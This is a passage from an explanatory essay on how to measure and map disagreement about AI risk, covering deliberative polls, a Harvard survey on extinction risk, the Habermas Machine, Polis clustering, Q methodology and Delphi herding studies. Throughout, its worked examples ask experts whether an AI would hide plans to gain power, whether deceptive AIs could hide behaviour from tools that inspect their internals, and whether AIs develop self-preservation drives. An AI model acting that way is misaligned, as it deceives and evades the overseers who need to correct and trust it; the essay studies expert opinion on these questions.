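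Participants in these two forums and the AI glasses poll were asked whether AI had a positive impact on their lives. The share who said it did rose after deliberation in all ten national samples, by between 1.1 points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. In the United States it rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in 2023 and from 38.2% to 47.2% in 2025. The second American sample finished less positive than the first had been at the start. American opinion seems to have shifted more between the two polls than during either deliberation, which is a good reason to insist on a control group.

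The AI glasses poll has the most detailed recent figures. The table leaves out people who placed themselves in the middle.

| Proposal | Support, before → after | Oppose, before → after | No opinion, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process the surroundings and decide when to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% |
| Glasses work out what to record but ask first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 29.4% → 32.9% | 14.9% → 4.4% |
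| Glasses record only when the user tells them to | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 1.9% |
| Workplaces and schools set their own rules | 62.7% → 80.4% | 20.6% → 8.5% | 6.7% → 1.7% |
| Governments set the rules for public places | 31.6% → 38.9% | 48.8% → 46.4% | 10.6% → 3.2% |

Discussion brought people closer to agreement on some proposals but not on others. In the second row, support and opposition both grew, because people who had started without an opinion ended up on both sides. The average rating hardly moved, from 5.57 to 5.61 on a scale from 0 to 10. In the last row, the 7.3-point rise in support for government rules could easily mislead, because the share with no opinion fell by 7.4 points and the change in the average rating was well within the range expected by chance.

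Discussion also changed which groups disagreed. City, suburban and rural participants differed significantly on ten proposals before deliberating and on two afterwards. Significant differences by education rose from one proposal to seven. No single pair of groups differed significantly in either case, so these patterns are weak evidence. Stanford FSI's *Information Technology* describes a parallel forum with 250 people in India. They slightly preferred that governments decide how people may use the glasses in public, while the Americans preferred to leave it to individuals.

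The control group completed both surveys, but the lab's report compares its answers with the participants' only for the first survey. Some of the changes in the table could therefore have happened without deliberation.

Two other polls took place at about the same time. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare. It had 202 participants from across the country, with 273 controls, and 52 from Colorado, with 67 controls. A month later, six companies including Meta and Microsoft joined a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if users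 had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Neither summary gives before-and-after percentages. The lab has announced another industry forum for 2026.

### Why informed citizens cannot stand in for experts

These polls covered consumer products and regulation. A poll on alignment could use the same design, but it would show how informed members of the public disagree, not how experts do, because the experts answer participants' questions and are not surveyed themselves. If 60% of the sample ended up worried about unintended goals, the pessimists might have had better evidence, or they might only have been better speakers.

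The knowledge tests in the AI glasses poll give a more specific reason for caution. After deliberation, 79% of participants could identify an accurate description of frontier AI, up from 51%. But the share who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47%, and the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose from 12% to 13%. The lab concludes that deliberation clarified definitions but did not necessarily improve understanding of how AI works. Disputes about alignment depend largely on what training does to a system, and participants found this kind of knowledge hardest to learn.

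Lay panels are better suited to questions of value, on which experts have no special authority, such as how much risk of catastrophe to accept in exchange for faster medical progress. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would be representative of humanity and independent of both AI labs and national governments. It would still depend on experts for its forecasts, and it would hear the same disagreement among them.

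### What a poll of alignment experts would need

Nobody appears to have published a deliberative poll of alignment experts. The 2023 adversarial collaboration came fairly close, but it had no random sample or control group.

The organisers would first need a list of alignment experts. No register of them exists, though there are census figures for adult Americans. A list of everyone who had published on alignment at a major conference would leave out many people at companies, while a list of staff at safety organisations would leave out most sceptics. People on the list could also decline, and those who accepted might be unusual, as in the LEAP panel. Small numbers are less of a problem, because a random sample of 100 from a list of 500 would estimate a percentage to within about nine points.

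Both sides would also have to accept the briefing papers. The sceptics in the 2023 project gave an incomplete summary of their opponents' case, so each side should probably write its own half and answer questions about it. Agreeing on these papers might take longer than the poll. The work would still be useful, because any failure to agree on a description of the dispute would identify another disagreement.

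The control group would be harder to arrange than in a poll of the public, because alignment researchers know each other. A participant who heard a striking argument on Saturday could repeat it to a colleague in the control group on Monday. If both changed their minds, the poll would seem to have had no effect. The organisers could limit this by running the second survey on the last day of the event. They could also promise the control group its own event later, which might persuade busy people to fill in two questionnaires.

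### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

The closest thing to such a poll on existential risk is much less rigorous. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and from the AI safety community, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

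*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event, out of about 180 who attended. For the main question, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

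The changes depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

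People who had heard "a great deal" about the subject became slightly more worried on average after discussing it. Only the self-described experts became less worried on average, and only two of the ten changed their answers. If each of those two had been equally likely to move either way, there would have been a one-in-four chance of both becoming less worried. These results don't show that people who know the subject become less worried when they discuss it.

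The overall pattern, that people who knew more changed less, is better supported. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could engage more with counterarguments, such as the idea that language models understand human values better because they learn from human data. A simpler explanation is that the experts had already heard most of what Soares said. The measurement may also be flawed, because the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just found the argument new and convincing might have decided in hindsight that they had known only a little.

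The event lacks nearly everything Fishkin asks for in a deliberative poll. The audience chose to attend, there was no control group, and only one side presented its case. The median AI researcher in a large 2023 survey answered a similar question with 5%, so even the experts in this audience may have been unusual. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares note that people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that their beliefs really changed. But a persuasive talk would raise confidence even if its arguments were unsound.

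The survey shows why a poll of the public is a poor guide to what a poll of experts would find. If the effect of discussion depends on how much people already know, the large changes among newcomers are weak evidence of how experts would react.

### Letting an AI write the common ground

A deliberative poll produces percentages, but researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that produces a statement instead. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports their experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

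Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to each other. One language model drafts perhaps 32 candidate statements meant to express what the group has in common. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system then runs a simulated election on these predicted rankings, using a ranked-choice rule called the Schulze method. If one draft would beat every other head-to-head, it wins.

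In the experiments, participants ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then produced revised drafts and repeated the process. Each question took about 15 minutes. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election raised people's approval more than any other part of the system did.

The results were good by the standard the designers chose. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators. Groups were also less divided at the end. The first statements gave minority opinions weight roughly in proportion to their share of the group, and the revised statements gave them more.

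According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), participants' support tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones. This can be true even if minorities influenced the statements, because a statement may mention the minority's objection while its readers move toward the majority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that minorities had this influence only on average, so a coalition of, say, 30% has no guarantee of it in any particular group. The paper proposes looking for a voting rule that would provide one.

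A statement that everyone accepts may also avoid the dispute. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in small groups but warn that, with thousands of people, a system that maximises approval might produce something short and bland. They suggest working in stages, with a thousand people split among 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then combine the statements in clusters of ten. Anyone could inspect the statements at each stage. But if three people at every table held the same minority view and no table's statement included it, the first stage would drop a view held by 300 people.

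Some critics object to making consensus the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to be organised around reaching consensus. Others worry that language models summarise discussions inaccurately. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that their summaries systematically underrepresent minority views and change with the order in which the model reads the contributions.

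The choice of target is probably the main problem for mapping disagreement, but designers could change it. The same system could draft descriptions of a dispute and choose the one that each side would accept as a fair account of its position. Nobody seems to have tried this with alignment experts.

*Habermolt* (2026) describes a newer system in which AI representatives deliberate in place of most participants. This reduces the demand on human attention, which now limits these exercises more than the mediator does. For experts, the system has the same weakness as the ready-made worldviews on Herrington's website, since a representative can only guess how an expert would respond to an argument the expert has never heard.

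### The test-case claim before and after discussion

Suppose organisers draw 200 names at random from an agreed list of alignment researchers, and assign half to a weekend of discussion and half to a control group. They ask both groups about the strong version of the test-case claim, that the AI would hide plans to gain power. Before the weekend, 30% of each group think this is more likely than not. Afterwards, 42% of the participants think so. The share in the control group also rises, to 37%, because a company has published an alarming test result in the meantime.

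The estimated effect of the discussion is 12 − 7 = 5 points. If 16 participants had moved up and 4 down, and 10 controls up and 3 down, the standard error of that estimate would be about 5.6 points, so the discussion may have had no effect. A larger sample would reduce this error, but the field may not have many more people to invite.

An AI mediator would produce a different kind of result for the nine experts on the imagined Delphi panel, whose answers to the strong version ranged from 1% to 80%. Suppose the mediator offers three statements: that such a system would probably hide plans, that it probably would not, and that developers should keep improving their tests for hidden plans. The experts at 70% and 80% rank the first statement highest and the second lowest. Those at 1%, 2% and 3% do the reverse. The other four, who are less sure, rank the third statement highest.

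The third statement wins, beating the first by seven votes to two and the second by six to three. All nine experts could sign it without changing any of their probability estimates.

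## How opinion clustering groups people by their votes

Like the AI mediator, opinion clustering can find statements that nearly everyone accepts, but it also shows which statements divide people and which people vote alike. The best-known tool for it is Polis, an open-source website from 2012. Participants see short statements one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass on each.

### The case for letting groups emerge from votes

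In an ordinary survey, the researcher decides what the dispute is about before anyone answers, whereas in Polis any participant can add a statement for the others to vote on. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, argue that this moves control over the agenda from the organisers to the participants. That would be useful in alignment, where people often object to how the other side has framed the question.

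Participants can't reply to statements, so long arguments can't develop under them. Someone who dislikes a statement can vote against it or write a better one. The software groups people only by their votes, so it never processes the text of the statements, and nobody has to identify as an optimist or a pessimist.

Small and colleagues' main example is a 2015 conversation about whether Uber should operate in Taiwan. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and the final analysis covered 1,238 of them and 98 statements. The participants fell into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. The opponents tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Both groups wanted Uber drivers to carry liability insurance. A survey that asked only about manners would not have shown where the groups agreed.

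In practice, participants only partly control which statements they vote on. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, in which organisers wrote a median of 23 statements before voting began. Overall, moderators rejected about 45% of participants' statements, although the share was lower in the typical conversation.

### From votes to groups

Polis starts with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. The software leaves out people who have voted on fewer than seven statements.

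Most people don't see every statement, so the table has gaps. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. Suppose six people agree that a capable AI would recognise a test, two disagree and two pass. The average is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4, so everyone who hasn't voted on the statement gets 0.4.

With 100 statements, each person is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Principal component analysis reduces this to a two-dimensional map. It finds the direction along which people differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation. Neither axis stands for any particular statement, as the University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* points out. In the Uber conversation, the first axis separated supporters from opponents, and the second mostly reflected attitudes to regulation.

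People who vote on few statements end up near the middle of the map, because their rows consist mostly of averages. Polis therefore multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, this doubles the distance.

The next step, k-means clustering, divides the people on the map into *k* groups. The algorithm picks *k* centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until nobody changes group. Polis does this for every *k* from 2 to 5 and compares the results using the silhouette coefficient, which for one person is

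*s* = (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*).

Here *a* is the person's average distance from the members of their own group, and *b* is their average distance from the members of the nearest other group. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, *s* is 0.67. A value near 1 means the person clearly belongs in their group, and a negative value means they are closer to another group. Polis chooses the *k* with the best silhouette, but it changes the display only after a new *k* has scored best four times in a row.

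Finally, Polis looks for statements typical of each group. It estimates the probability that a member of a group agrees with a statement as

*P* = (agree votes + 1)/(votes + 2),

counting only that group's votes. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted and keep it away from 0% and 100% when only a few people have. Polis then divides this by the same estimate for everyone outside the group. If 60 of a group's 80 members agree with a statement and 5 of the 20 other people do, the members are about 2.7 times as likely to agree. Polis makes the same calculation for disagreement, and ranks statements higher when the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

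### Scoring agreement across groups

To find common ground, Polis multiplies the groups' probabilities of agreement together. This gives the group-informed consensus score:

Consensus = product over groups of (agree votes + 1)/(votes + 2).

Suppose there are two groups, one of 80 people and one of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Agree overall | Consensus score |
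|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 4 | 76 | 73/82 × 5/22 = 0.20 |
| Second | 56 | 14 | 70 | 57/82 × 15/22 = 0.47 |

The second statement scores higher, even though fewer people agree with it, because 70% of each group supports it. A small group can therefore keep a statement's score low by voting against it. Small and colleagues intend this to protect minorities.

The score also depends on how many groups Polis finds. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and about 0.33 with five. Comparing scores between two conversations without checking the number of groups in each would be a mistake.

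### What Polis has found about AI

In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) opened a Polis conversation about AI after a public letter called for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments. CIP planned to use where participants agreed and disagreed to structure a series of public assemblies. It warned that the map of opinions could not be fully representative because anyone who found the page could vote.

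In *Polis 2.0*, Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill describe a conversation with a more carefully chosen sample. They used quotas to recruit over 1,000 Americans, though the sample had slightly too many Democrats and too few people under 25. Participants cast 87,317 votes on about 150 statements from the organisers and about 1,000 of their own.

Polis divided the participants into groups of 773 and 273. The larger group had a higher share of Democrats and independents and was very interested in regulating AI. The smaller group was more Republican, more optimistic about AI and a bit more worried about government overreach. As with Uber, the groups agreed on more than their descriptions suggest. Both thought that AI needs regulation to prevent misuse and protect privacy, and that social media should label posts made by AI. But the average participant voted 77 times, so more than nine tenths of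 the table of votes was empty.

No one appears to have published a Polis conversation restricted to alignment researchers. The closest is a poll on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write. *Poll Results on AGI* reports that 74 people cast 2,095 votes on 55 statements, and that Polis sorted 70 of them into two groups. Three quarters of the voters agreed that corporate or academic labs were likely to build AGI before any state did.

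While voting was still open, the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AGI was more likely than not to arrive before 2040. The group that doubted this also tended to put the chance of an AI takeover below 15%. People who expect AGI later may be more confident that someone will make it safe, or they may be less impressed by AI in general, and the votes fit both explanations.

### Field's two viewpoints

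*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) also found two viewpoints in a survey of experts, but by a different method. Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and about a tenth were safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements that Field, with a language model's help, had drawn from interviews with AI researchers.

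Field calls one viewpoint "AI as a controllable tool". People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People with the other viewpoint, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

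Field's clusters are made up of beliefs, whereas Polis groups people. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the other. Many respondents must have held beliefs from both clusters. For instance, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements.

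Safety researchers stood out most on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Their average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But only about ten safety researchers took part, mostly from one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

Field suggests that some sceptics may doubt the risks because they don't know the research. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The causation could easily run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Halfway through the survey, respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their answers hardly changed. This is only slight evidence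 against Field's explanation, because a few minutes of reading may not make up for years of unfamiliarity.

### The 2026 community polls

In June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward began a series of polls to find out where the alignment community disagrees (*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, 2026). They work at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. For the second round, in July, they first polled a panel of researchers and then opened the polls to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, 2026).

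According to CaML, 14 panellists answered privately, and forum readers cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements. Both groups used a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). One statement, which bears directly on the test-case claim, was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that read their internal activity. Most forum voters (84%) agreed, but the panel was much more divided, with an average score of +0.4 and a standard deviation of 2.6.

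The panel tended to agree that extra work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) was more important than extra work on existential risks, while the forum tended to disagree. Their averages were +1.2 and −1.2, respectively.

A reader, Howie Lempel, objected that the panel was unrepresentative. By his count, about five of the 14 mainly studied animal welfare or digital sentience, another worked on risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks), and at least one more was unusually focused on suffering. He doubted anyone would say that close to half of core alignment researchers work on such topics. CaML accepted that the panel leaned toward s-risks and offered to say so at the top of the post, but thought it helped to include people who had thought deeply about the area. Lempel's objection is a strong reason to disregard the panel's average on s-risks. It weakens the result on deceptive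 AIs less, because an interest in animal welfare has no obvious connection to that question.

CaML reported averages and spreads but did not cluster the voters. The forum's voters split into two opposing camps on whether AI safety researchers neglect non-human suffering. Clustering could show whether the same camps also disagree about deceptive AIs, which summaries of individual questions cannot show.

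### How far to trust the groups

Small and colleagues say that Polis needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements. With fewer, a handful of new votes can substantially change the map. *LessWrong Poll on AGI*, written while the poll was running, reports that the number of groups rose to five and then fell back to two.

Larger conversations have a similar problem. Gelauff took the final votes from 112 conversations and recalculated the number of groups under Polis's own rules. The recalculation gave the published number in only 70 conversations, a higher number in 33, and a lower one in 9. Polis starts each update from the previous grouping, so the order of votes can affect the outcome. Gelauff does not claim the recalculated numbers are better.

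Organisers can test whether the groups are stable by resampling the voters and clustering them again. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) did this for a survey about a city budget in Austin, Texas, and on average 98.6% of the responses stayed in the same group. Anyone who publishes a map of experts should report a figure like this, because without it readers can't tell a real division from an accident of sampling.

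Even two stable groups may not represent distinct camps. Polis cannot report a single group, because the silhouette coefficient requires at least two groups to compare. If experts' views were spread evenly from optimism to pessimism, k-means would still divide the experts into groups. About three quarters of the conversations in Gelauff's data ended with two groups, the minimum.

Missing votes are another weakness. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) notes that filling gaps with averages may seem crude and attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. In conversations that kept accepting new statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of those available. Polis also normally gives popular statements priority when selecting what to show next. After ten votes each, a statement that everyone accepted has 121 times the priority of one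 that everyone rejected, other things being equal. An unusual claim about alignment might therefore never reach the experts who would agree with it.

A short, fixed list of statements would largely solve this. Where participants had few enough statements to finish, the median participant voted on 93% of them. But with a fixed list, the experts could no longer shape the agenda, which was one of the main reasons to use Polis.

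Flattening the votes into a two-axis map also loses information. In the Uber conversation, the first axis captured 22% of the variance in votes and the second 6.2%, so the map left out about 72%. Some of that was probably noise, but Polis forms its groups from the flat map, so two people can land in the same group while disagreeing about something important that neither axis captures. Grossi adds that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that k-means can put people in a group whose centre is far from their position.

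Votes are also ambiguous. In the CaML polls, people who agreed that AI safety researchers neglect non-human suffering tended to compare the attention researchers give it with the moral stakes, while those who disagreed compared it with the attention most people give it. The two groups might well accept each other's claims. In the comments on CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, one reader wrote that his answers to some questions could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. Polis would count such a vote like any other, and it would also count votes from fake accounts.

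Some methods represent opinions without forming groups. Grossi describes algorithms from social choice theory that choose a short list of statements to represent everyone's views. Suppose 80 people agree with statements A and B, 20 agree only with C, and the list holds two statements. One rule maximises the number of people who agree with at least one listed statement, so it selects C and either A or B. A proportional rule gives a list one point for the first statement each person agrees with and half a point for the second. It selects A and B, which score 120, over A and C, which score 100. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat in which participants felt better represented by a social choice method than by Polis.

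### Ranking statements with Q methodology

Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935, suits small groups of experts better. In a typical study, a few dozen participants each sort the same statements onto a grid that runs from "most disagree" to "most agree" and has a fixed number of places in each column. The researchers then calculate how similar each pair of rankings is and use factor analysis to find rankings that several people roughly share. They usually also interview participants about the statements placed at the two ends of the grid.

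Because the grid has limited places, people have to show what matters most to them. Suppose nine statements go on a grid with one place at −2, two at −1, three at 0, two at +1 and one at +2. Two experts place seven statements identically but swap the ones at +2 and −2. The correlation between their rankings is −0.33, so the analysis treats them as opponents. In Polis they might look like allies, because they would vote the same way on seven of the nine statements. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is poor at showing priorities, and have considered letting people mark statements as important.

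Q methodology also has everyone rank every statement, so the table has no gaps. However, the researchers choose the statements, and a person who agrees with nearly all of them still has to put some at the "disagree" end. The samples are small and usually chosen for variety, so they can't show what share of a field holds each view. For alignment, it might work best to let a large group write and vote on statements in Polis, and then ask about 30 experts to rank the most divisive ones.

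### The test-case claim on an opinion map

Polis would not be useful for the nine experts on the imagined Delphi panel. With so few people, the software considers only *k* = 2, so it would report two groups however the experts voted. It would have to put the expert who gave the strong version of the claim a 50% chance into one of them.

Suppose the organisers instead invite 60 alignment researchers, who all vote on the same 40 statements. Polis finds a group of 42 and a group of 18. The table shows how many people in each group agree with each of four statements.

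| Statement | Group of 42 | Group of 18 | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such an AI would hide plans to gain power | 4 | 16 | 0.10 |
| Developers' tests would catch hidden plans | 24 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Present training methods rarely produce hidden plans | 22 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Companies should publish the tests their models fail | 34 | 16 | 0.68 |

The two groups could work together on the last statement. Members of the larger group are optimistic for different reasons, although the first three statements make them look like a single camp. In the individual votes, 20 of the 42 agree only that tests would catch hidden plans, 18 agree only that training rarely produces them, and 4 agree with both. An experiment showing that the tests don't work should worry the first 20, but the other 22 could still rely on their view of training.

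## Do experts learn from one another or conform?

Advocates of structured methods disagree about whether experts should see each other's answers. The designers of Delphi panels thought they should, because every expert knows something the others don't. Critics would rather collect all the answers first, because errors cancel out in an average only if people make different ones. Both sides expect answers to converge once experts see them, but they disagree about whether that happens because experts learn from one another or because they conform.

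### Evidence and popularity

Herding is moving toward other people's answers because they gave them, not because of the reasons behind them. Moving toward someone's answer isn't always herding. If a careful colleague gives the test-case claim 80%, she may have evidence that others lack, so they can reasonably move toward her estimate before she explains it. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) uses an older distinction between informational influence, where people treat others' answers as evidence, and normative influence, where they want to fit in. It cites a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people who answered anonymously conformed less than people who could see each other, but still conformed.

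How far an expert should change their estimate after hearing from another depends on whether the other's evidence is new to them. Suppose two experts start at 50% on the test-case claim, and each sees an experimental result that justifies moving to 80%, or odds of four to one. If they saw two independent experiments, comparing notes multiplies the odds to sixteen to one, and both should move to 94%. If they saw the same experiment, they should stay at 80%. Experts who just average their answers end up at 80% in both cases. Learning from one another can therefore move a group outside the range of its original answers, while copying keeps it within that range.

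When the true answer later becomes known, researchers can check more directly whether experts learned from one another or conformed. In *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, Pilgrim and Becker (2024) ask whether groups move toward the answers of accurate people or of people who were already close to the average. Suppose three experts estimate the share of hidden plans that a test will catch, and answer 40%, 50% and 75%. Their average is 55%, and the true share turns out to be 70%, so the average is 15 points off. If they all converge on 50%, the answer closest to the average, the error grows to 20 points, but if they all converge on 75%, the most accurate answer, it falls to 5.

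In general, if *m* is the distance between the group's average and the truth at the start, then

new distance / old distance = 1 + *c*(*SH* − *TA*)/(2*m*²).

Here *c* measures how unequal people's influence is, *H* is the correlation between influence and closeness to the average, and *A* is the correlation between influence and accuracy. *S* and *T* are the standard deviations of people's squared distances from the average and from the truth. *H* is high when a panel herds, and *A* is high when it learns. Pilgrim and Becker could not calculate either correlation for the six experimental datasets they reanalysed, because the data did not show each person's influence. An alignment panel could record whose comments led others to revise, but it could calculate *A* only for questions that resolve soon.

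### What panellists do with false feedback

Another approach is to give a panel invented results. In a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book on Delphi, Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer report trying this with 21 members of a transport planning class. They had the participants rate nine goals for a hypothetical road link on a nine-point scale, over four rounds. After the first round, the researchers altered the distribution of ratings for the goal of minimising construction and operating costs, so that the group seemed to care about it much less than it did. They chose this goal partly because the participants had seemed to agree about it.

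In the second round, some people lowered their ratings toward the false average. They then saw the true second-round results, and by the third round the distribution looked much as it had at the start. The average was 6.14 in the first round and 5.86 in the last. Scheibe and colleagues call the remaining difference a residual effect of the false feedback, but the averages for five of the other eight goals, which had true feedback, changed by about as much or more.

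Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant had earlier found a more lasting effect in a Delphi on teacher education. Their panellists first rated one goal low, then rated it above average after false feedback. In a later experiment, participants with mathematical training estimated the areas of irregular shapes, and most moved their estimates toward a false group answer.

False feedback shows that numbers alone can change people's answers, but it does not show that people are conforming. Panellists did not know that the results were false, so they may have moved because they took them as evidence of what informed colleagues thought. The questionnaire that Scheibe and colleagues gave out afterwards is better evidence of conformity. The people who ended up closest to the most common answer tended to say that they had learned little from the feedback, and they were less satisfied with the results. The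 researchers worried that these people might later return to their original views. The process had moved so quickly that few participants wrote down reasons, and most of the feedback was histograms.

They also proposed ending a Delphi when the distribution of answers is stable, whether or not the experts agree. To measure stability, they added up the absolute changes in the number of people giving each answer between two rounds, halved the total and divided it by the number of participants. For one goal, the changes between the first two rounds totalled 12, equivalent to six of the 21 participants changing their answers, or about 29%. Between the next two rounds, the figure was under 10%. They treated anything below 15% as stable, because about that share of people changed their answers between rounds even when they already held the most common view. This rule suits a panel on alignment because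 the panel can finish with two opposed groups, without pressure on either to give way.

### Why two experiments seem to disagree

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich and divided them into groups of 12. Each student answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006, and gave five successive estimates for each. Between estimates, they saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's individual answers on others, and neither on the rest. The researchers paid the students for accuracy and gave them no reward for agreeing.

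Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread of estimates without significantly reducing the error of the group's average. It also left the true value nearer the edge of the group's range. A range built outward from the middle estimate typically had to include one more person's estimate on each side to cover the true value. Students who saw others' answers also became more confident than those who did not.

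These results are compatible with individual learning. Lorenz and colleagues use a theorem about squared errors:

error of the average = average error of individuals − spread of answers.

If the spread falls and the error of the average stays the same, the typical individual must have become more accurate. Suppose two people guess 20 and 60, and the truth is 50. Their average of 40 has a squared error of 100, their individual squared errors average 500, and the spread is 400. If both then move to 40, the average is no better, but the individual squared errors now average 100. Becker notes that a later reanalysis of the Zurich data found this kind of improvement.

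The loss of spread still matters to someone mapping disagreement, however, even if every individual's answer improves. Anyone who saw only the second round of this example would think both people had arrived at 40 independently. A panel can avoid this by publishing the first-round answers alongside the final ones.

In their own experiment, Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that the group's average can improve too. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Some were in networks of 40 where everyone had the same number of contacts, and others were in networks of the same size where one person had far more contacts than anyone else. People in both kinds of network saw the average of their contacts' answers and could revise their own twice. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

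In the equal networks, the spread of answers fell by 43%, the average individual error by 23% and the error of the group's average by 10%. In the control group, individual error fell by only 3% and the averages did not significantly improve. The networks with a central person showed no reliable change overall, because the result depended on that person's first answer. When that answer moved the group toward the truth, the error of the average fell by 43%, and when it moved the group away from it, the error rose by 19%.

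The equal networks improved mainly because people who were further from the truth revised their answers more. These people also tended to be further from their contacts' answers, but the pattern held after Becker accounted for this. He also simulated the Zurich experiment and concluded that it was probably too small to detect an improvement in the group's average.

Alignment experts probably don't know when to hold firm. In another chapter of the Delphi book, Klaus Brockhoff reports that when groups of German bank staff answered questions about finance, the people who rated their own expertise highest were not generally the most accurate. The bank staff could have looked up the answers afterwards, but people who forecast the behaviour of AI systems that don't exist yet get much less feedback on when their confidence is justified.

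The starting answers matter as well. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) argues from a model that whether influence helps depends on how diverse and accurate the group is to begin with. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reached a similar conclusion from four experiments with 2,885 people. When a few first estimates were far too high, groups did better with unequal influence, because those few errors greatly raise a plain average, while a randomly chosen most influential person is unlikely to have made one. When the first estimates were more evenly distributed, groups did better with equal influence.

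Estimates of AI catastrophe often have a long upper tail, as estimates of dangerous capabilities probably did in the 2026 Delphi. Such a tail is a weak argument for letting one expert lead, because probabilities, unlike the quantities in these experiments, cannot exceed 100%, and nobody knows whether the experts in the tail are wrong.

### Whether to show numbers or share reasons

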